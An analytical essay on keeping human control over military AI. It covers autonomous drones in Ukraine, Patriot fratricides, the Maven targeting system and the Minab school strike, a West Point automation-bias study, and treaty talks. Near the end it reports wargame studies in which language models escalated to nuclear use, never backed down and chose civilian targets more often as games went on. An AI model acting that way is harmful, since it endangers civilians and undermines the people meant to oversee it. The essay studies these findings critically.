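People may be able to make decisions before the fighting that they cannot make during it. White wants commanders to set the confidence level a machine must reach before it acts. They would demand near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis and accept less when defending against a fast attack. He also wants them to make restraint the automatic response to uncertainty, have teams try to fool their own systems, and order staffs at random to reconstruct a machine's plan by hand.

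Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, go further and propose replacing meaningful human control with meaningful human command as the standard. They think "control" implies managing a machine in detail, which becomes impractical when robots have more freedom and one person directs many of them. They base their proposal on mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. A commander states an operation's purpose, intended result and acceptable risk, then trusts subordinates to work out how to carry it out. Another critic of the old standard, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2026), faults the word "meaningful", which the proposed replacement keeps.

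Mission command works because subordinates understand what the commander wants. A lieutenant who arrives at a ruined bridge knows the purpose was to cross the river and looks for a ford. A modern language model might also do this if given the order in plain words. But Horowitz and Kahn write in their Council on Foreign Relations article that software running on a weapon needs narrow, well-defined functions, and it is not yet clear what a language model would add. A program that only recognises tanks cannot detect when destroying them no longer serves the commander's purpose. Hepworth and colleagues themselves conclude that machines can satisfy several principles of mission command only in some contexts.

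Confidence thresholds have a different weakness. Surprise attacks are so rare that almost every alarm from an early-warning program would be false, even if the program were right 99.99 per cent of the time. Suppose it checks the sky every minute and wrongly detects an attack once in 10,000 checks. It makes 1,440 checks a day, so it gives a false alarm about once a week. A commander who wants near-certainty needs to know how likely an attack is once the alarm has sounded, and nobody has much data on that.

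A military circuit breaker can work even if nobody foresees what will go wrong. For example, a commander might let a group of drones attack vehicles in one valley for 30 minutes, with a maximum of ten strikes, after which a person must renew permission. If each program in the booksellers' spiral had stopped for a human check after five rounds, the $135 book would have reached about $440 instead of more than $23 million, even if nobody had foreseen the spiral.

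Suppose that refugees enter the valley after 20 minutes. A rule against attacking civilians helps only if the drones recognise them as civilians, and they may not if the refugees are riding in army trucks. The limits on time, area and number of strikes still hold, because they do not depend on identifying targets correctly. They cannot save the people in the first truck, but they restrict how much further harm the drones can do. By the standard of meaningful human control, the commander had the authority to set the limits but lacked the information to judge the attack that took place. Limits set in advance therefore give control over the scale of a mistake, but over an individual attack only while events stay close to what the commander expected.

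An enemy can also exploit these limits. If it knows that a ship's gun stops after ten shots, it can send more missiles than ten shots can stop. The limits suit attacking drones, which can usually wait, much better than a ship's last defence.

Commanders have their own reasons to accept the disadvantages of keeping people in control. They do not want weapons that fire on their own troops or keep attacking after a ceasefire. Just Security once asked why armed forces had so few fully autonomous weapons if they were so valuable. Many countries had built automatic defences for vehicles, but it could find only one weapon in use, Israel's Harpy, that searched a wide area for targets and attacked them by itself. Technical difficulty cannot fully explain why there were so few, because Harpy only has to find radars, which reveal their position by transmitting.

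Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports American commanders saying that AI should support the kill chain without controlling it. It also asserts that China and Russia have no qualms about replacing people. Commanders' preference for human control does slow the race to automate, but it does so less if each side thinks only its own officers have that preference.

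### Automation that gives leaders more time

Scharre accepts that automation can also slow decisions. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green say that autonomous systems, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable and give decision-makers more time in a crisis. They also warn that automation bias and fighting at machine speed could cause unintended escalation.

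Suppose a president has ten minutes between the first warning of an attack and the deadline for a decision. If officers need seven of those minutes to compare satellite and radar data, the president has three left to make a judgement. Software that makes the comparison in two minutes would speed up the preparation and leave the president eight minutes for the judgement.

This works only if people use the minutes to think. Horowitz warns that a country that trusts its early-warning software completely might employ fewer watch officers or remove them from the decision. A future Petrov might also trust the machine too much to question it. Horowitz expects this danger to be greatest when people think a technology is better than it is. Later, people may instead distrust software that has become reliable.

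In 1973 Fred Iklé, who later became a Pentagon official, argued for using the time. The Center for Public Integrity quotes him as calling time "the best healer of mistakes, whether technical or human". It also reports the opposing view, that computers might make fewer mistakes than people. Both views can be true. A president with eight minutes and good software is better placed than one with three minutes and tired officers, but the extra time doesn't help if the software has already launched the missiles.

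### Limits by agreement

A country that restrains its own machines still has to worry about its rival's, so Scharre wants states to take confidence-building measures, which make their intentions clearer. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to reduce dangerous encounters between their navies. The new agreement would give countries a forum to share information about military systems that use machine learning. If one country's drone rammed another's ship, officials would have a way to explain that it had malfunctioned, though this would help least in a clash that ended before they could contact each other.

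Governments have found it easiest to agree about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over them. For other weapons, sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military AI, but it has no legal force. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign a separate joint declaration at a 2026 summit in Spain.

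Talks on binding rules take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member countries. On 4 September 2026 its expert group agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that the description covers combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The wording might include sensors or software in a network that only sometimes operates without a person. It probably excludes a system in which an officer approves every attack, even if the officer has ten seconds to decide. A treaty built on this description would therefore not restrict much of the speeding-up in target selection.

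The convention's members met again from 16 to 21 November to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Halfway through, 98 states supported such rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

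*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a treaty supporter's account, describes how the text changed over the last night. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, supporters had given up on a clear promise of a treaty and were offering to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. An hour and a half later, the text had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions.

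The final decision does not specify whether the instrument will be legally binding. Foulkes (2026) reported in *Killer robots* that humanitarian groups warned military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy. The experts are due to report in 2028, and Russia or the United States could still veto a binding protocol then. Countries that want one sooner would have to negotiate it outside the convention, probably without the powers whose weapons worry them most.

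## What wars and experiments show so far

### Reaction time and jamming

On 6 July 2026, four months before the delegates met in Geneva, a Russian drone that seems to fit their description of an autonomous weapon killed three people near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap plywood aircraft that explodes on its target. It flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. The investigators believe an operator programmed it to fly to the petrol station, where an onboard computer costing a few hundred dollars picked the final target from the kinds of object it was trained to recognise, such as propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental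 Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby.

The evidence that no person chose the final target is good but incomplete. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and experts could read the terrain images and code on the computer because nobody had encrypted them. But almost all of this evidence comes from one side in the war, and the New York Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

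The Molniya had no operator because Russia removed the video link, which Ukraine jams. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, says in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that electronic warfare can do nothing against a drone with no control channel or satellite navigation. Speed does not explain the operator's absence. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) gives the drone a range of up to 40 kilometres. At 100 kilometres an hour, that trip would take 24 minutes, and an operator with a working video link could have used the last few minutes to look for people near the tanks.

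A ship's defensive gun is the opposite case, because its crew is short of time and a perfect radio link would not give them more. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, notes that automated air defences act alone only within narrow limits that people set in advance. Jamming, unlike a shortage of time, also has a remedy. According to Euromaidan Press, Russia is already testing a Molniya connected to its operator by a trailing glass fibre, which no jammer can block.

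Jamming can still produce a race much like the one Scharre describes. Ukraine's jammers gave Russia a reason to remove the operator, and Meduza reports that Ukraine is testing drones that choose their own targets in Crimea. This race would continue even if the drones were slow. But so far, most AI on drones in this war has only steered them to a target that an operator had already picked.

American forces have moved more slowly. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) found that American drones still need a lot of attention from pilots and that the military's AI mostly helps people sort data. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed defence officials, Ukrainian soldiers and people in the industry. He blames the slow pace on entrenched habits, slow bureaucracy and a weakened industrial base.

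Steckler expects that a total war against a rival such as China would remove most of these obstacles, though not the shortage of drone parts made outside China. If he is right, the obstacles protect human control mainly in peacetime and small wars, and would weaken when the pressure to match a rival was strongest. This part of the study is a forecast, because nobody has seen such a war.

### Patriot and the Vincennes

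Requiring a person to approve an attack may not prevent a mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and Scharre examines both cases in *Army of None*. On 23 March a battery's computer classified a returning British Tornado as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

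On 2 April another Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust it.

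Patriot batteries also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in that campaign, so the two friendly aircraft were a large share of a small number of engagements. In the first accident, a person approved the attack but had little time or information to question it. In the second, a person gave an order without meaning to approve an attack.

People also sometimes wrongly distrust machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule to distrust the machine would not have helped in that case.

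### A thousand targets in a day

The US campaign against Iran in 2026 tested human approval on a much larger scale. The main tool was the Maven Smart System, decision-support software built by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven puts data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources on one map, and that its AI draws yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can select a target, compare the weapons that can reach it and order the strike, all in the same program. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war.

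CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper as saying in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could reduce hours or even days of work to seconds.

Defense One (2026), drawing on military statements, reported more than 1,000 targets struck on 28 February, the first day of Operation Epic Fury. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives a total of about 6,000 for those 13 days. A later fact sheet from the command gives more than 11,000 after 29 days, and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives more than 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day. Dividing the increase between totals by the days elapsed gives a rough daily rate.

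| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2–13 | 5,000 | 420 |
| Days 14–29 | 5,000 | 310 |
| Days 30–38 | 2,000 | 220 |

The campaign was fastest on its first day, but staffs had prepared for that day long before. IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* quotes General Dan Caine, the most senior US officer, as calling the campaign "the culmination of months and in some cases years of deliberate planning". The rate then fell by more than three quarters. The official figures don't show whether the Americans were running out of targets, weapons or time to find more. They also don't show how many targets Maven suggested or how long anyone spent checking each one.

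Militaries can partly choose how long people spend reviewing targets, because they can add reviewers. If one person spent 20 minutes reviewing each target, 1,000 targets in a day would take 333 hours of work. That would require about 14 reviewers on duty at all times, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts. At the campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, five reviewers at a time would be enough. Adding 42 people would triple the size of a 20-person Maven cell but leave it far smaller than the cell of 2,000.

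The calculation leaves out the training and recent images that reviewers need, and one reviewer per strike may not be enough. Summers describes the British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike could be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it should happen. Giving each adviser 20 minutes would double the number of reviewers needed at any one time to 28.

Faster software can give people more time for analysis. Drew Cukor, the first director of the Pentagon project that produced Maven, said staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Suppose a target once took 100 minutes and software cuts the collecting from 97 minutes to 10. Staff could then analyse the target for 30 minutes instead of three and still finish in less than half the time. Or they could keep the analysis at three minutes and handle seven targets in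 the time one used to take.

Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza also suggests that commanders have a choice. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) cites reports that the system produced a database of some 37,000 potential human targets. Kahn and colleagues think early reports were probably wrong to say that officers had only seconds to check each target. In their view, the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders were willing to accept.

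### The school in Minab

On the first day of Epic Fury, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun. The Pentagon had not published the results by late September, so most of what is known about the causes comes from officials who spoke to journalists.

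凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, reports that Pentagon investigators traced the US strike on an Iranian primary school to a series of mistakes going back years. The military had classified the site as a military facility, but commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military database.

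The investigators also found that some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence.

Earlier leaks put more of the blame on commanders. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officers ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's own targeting software to check old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’* adds that senior commanders did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. The earlier leaks and the later account can both be true if some people ignored one program's warnings while others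 waited for a warning from Maven.

Some coverage claims more than this evidence supports. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) names only AI in its headline, but the article lists old intelligence, old images and staff cuts as well as overreliance on AI. None of these accounts describes a program that chose the school by itself or misread a picture of it.

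Tempo probably contributed, though over weeks or months rather than seconds. Staff hurried to finish the lists and skipped checks that would have delayed them. As with the decoys in the village, working faster only meant that an attack based on wrong information happened sooner. A twenty-minute review would probably have saved the school if the reviewer had opened a recent image, but not if they had only reread the database entry. Moffett reports that a UN fact-finding mission called the strike a likely war crime because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

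At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The witnesses warned of this risk but did not measure it. Minab supports the claim about human approval better than the claim about time, since people had years to correct the error.

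### What the cadets did

Kahn and colleagues tested how readily future officers follow bad advice from a machine. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

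In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, about 45 per cent of the time.

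The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard the adviser had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the testing was good, but it also means a program's reputation affects how carefully people check it.

The experiment does not show the effect of time pressure. Participants had ten seconds to identify an aircraft in the easier rounds and seven in the harder ones, but the harder rounds also hid more of the picture, and the researchers do not report a separate effect of time. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer.

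The participants also had an advantage in committing to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Maven user may see the yellow box first. That limits how far the results apply to Maven, but it suggests a simple safeguard, which is to have some reviewers judge an image before the software shows them its answer. The study also doesn't establish whether training explains the difference between the cadets and the public, since the two groups differed in other ways too.

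### Wargames about escalation

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by the research organisation RAND, describes a wargame set in a future crisis in East Asia. Human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems, and some changed the systems' settings to show resolve. RAND concluded that the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. This is the most direct experimental evidence that a flash war could happen, but it is weak. The result depended partly on how the organisers expected future machines to behave, and there was no matching game with slower machines to show how much speed mattered.

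More recent games use language models instead of human players. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of them, and no model chose to give in. One model, GPT-5.2, was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline. A deadline is different from machine speed, because a player who knows the game will end soon has a reason to gamble however slowly the turns pass.

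For *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three models chose some civilian targets. LLaMA ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. The average score for the civilian harm that the models accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

Both sets of games test what models choose, but they don't test the effect of choosing faster. If a model grows more violent with every turn, shorter turns would bring the violence sooner and leave people less time to stop it. But the games leave out the officers who would read the advice and could reject it, and Drinkall's models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. A better test would give the same teams the same crisis and vary only the time per turn. Another version could add a pause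 in which a person had to approve the next move.

The war with Iran offers some evidence against the argument. CENTCOM states that its forces began the operation at the president's direction, and Caine described months or years of planning. Fast targeting did not take the decision to start the war away from political leaders. But Iran's air power was far weaker than America's, so the war provides little evidence of how two equally fast forces would react to each other.

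### Faster strikes without victory

The war with Iran is a better test of whether speed brings victory. In "The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling" (Noema, August 2026), John Arquilla argued that AI-aided air power had failed against Iran. Steckler found in the same month that AI had greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes, but that this had not led to strategic success.

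The failure weakens the second premise of Scharre's argument, that the faster side gains an advantage. Maven helped the Americans hit more targets, but hitting them did not produce the political result they wanted. Speed may still have helped, since the same campaign might have gone worse with slower targeting, and a bad strategy can waste a real advantage. By 6 April CENTCOM had also counted more than 155 Iranian vessels damaged or destroyed.

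The pressure to automate may continue even when striking more targets does not achieve a government's aims. A commander can see within a day that a new system has struck more targets, but the government may need months to learn that the strikes have not worked.
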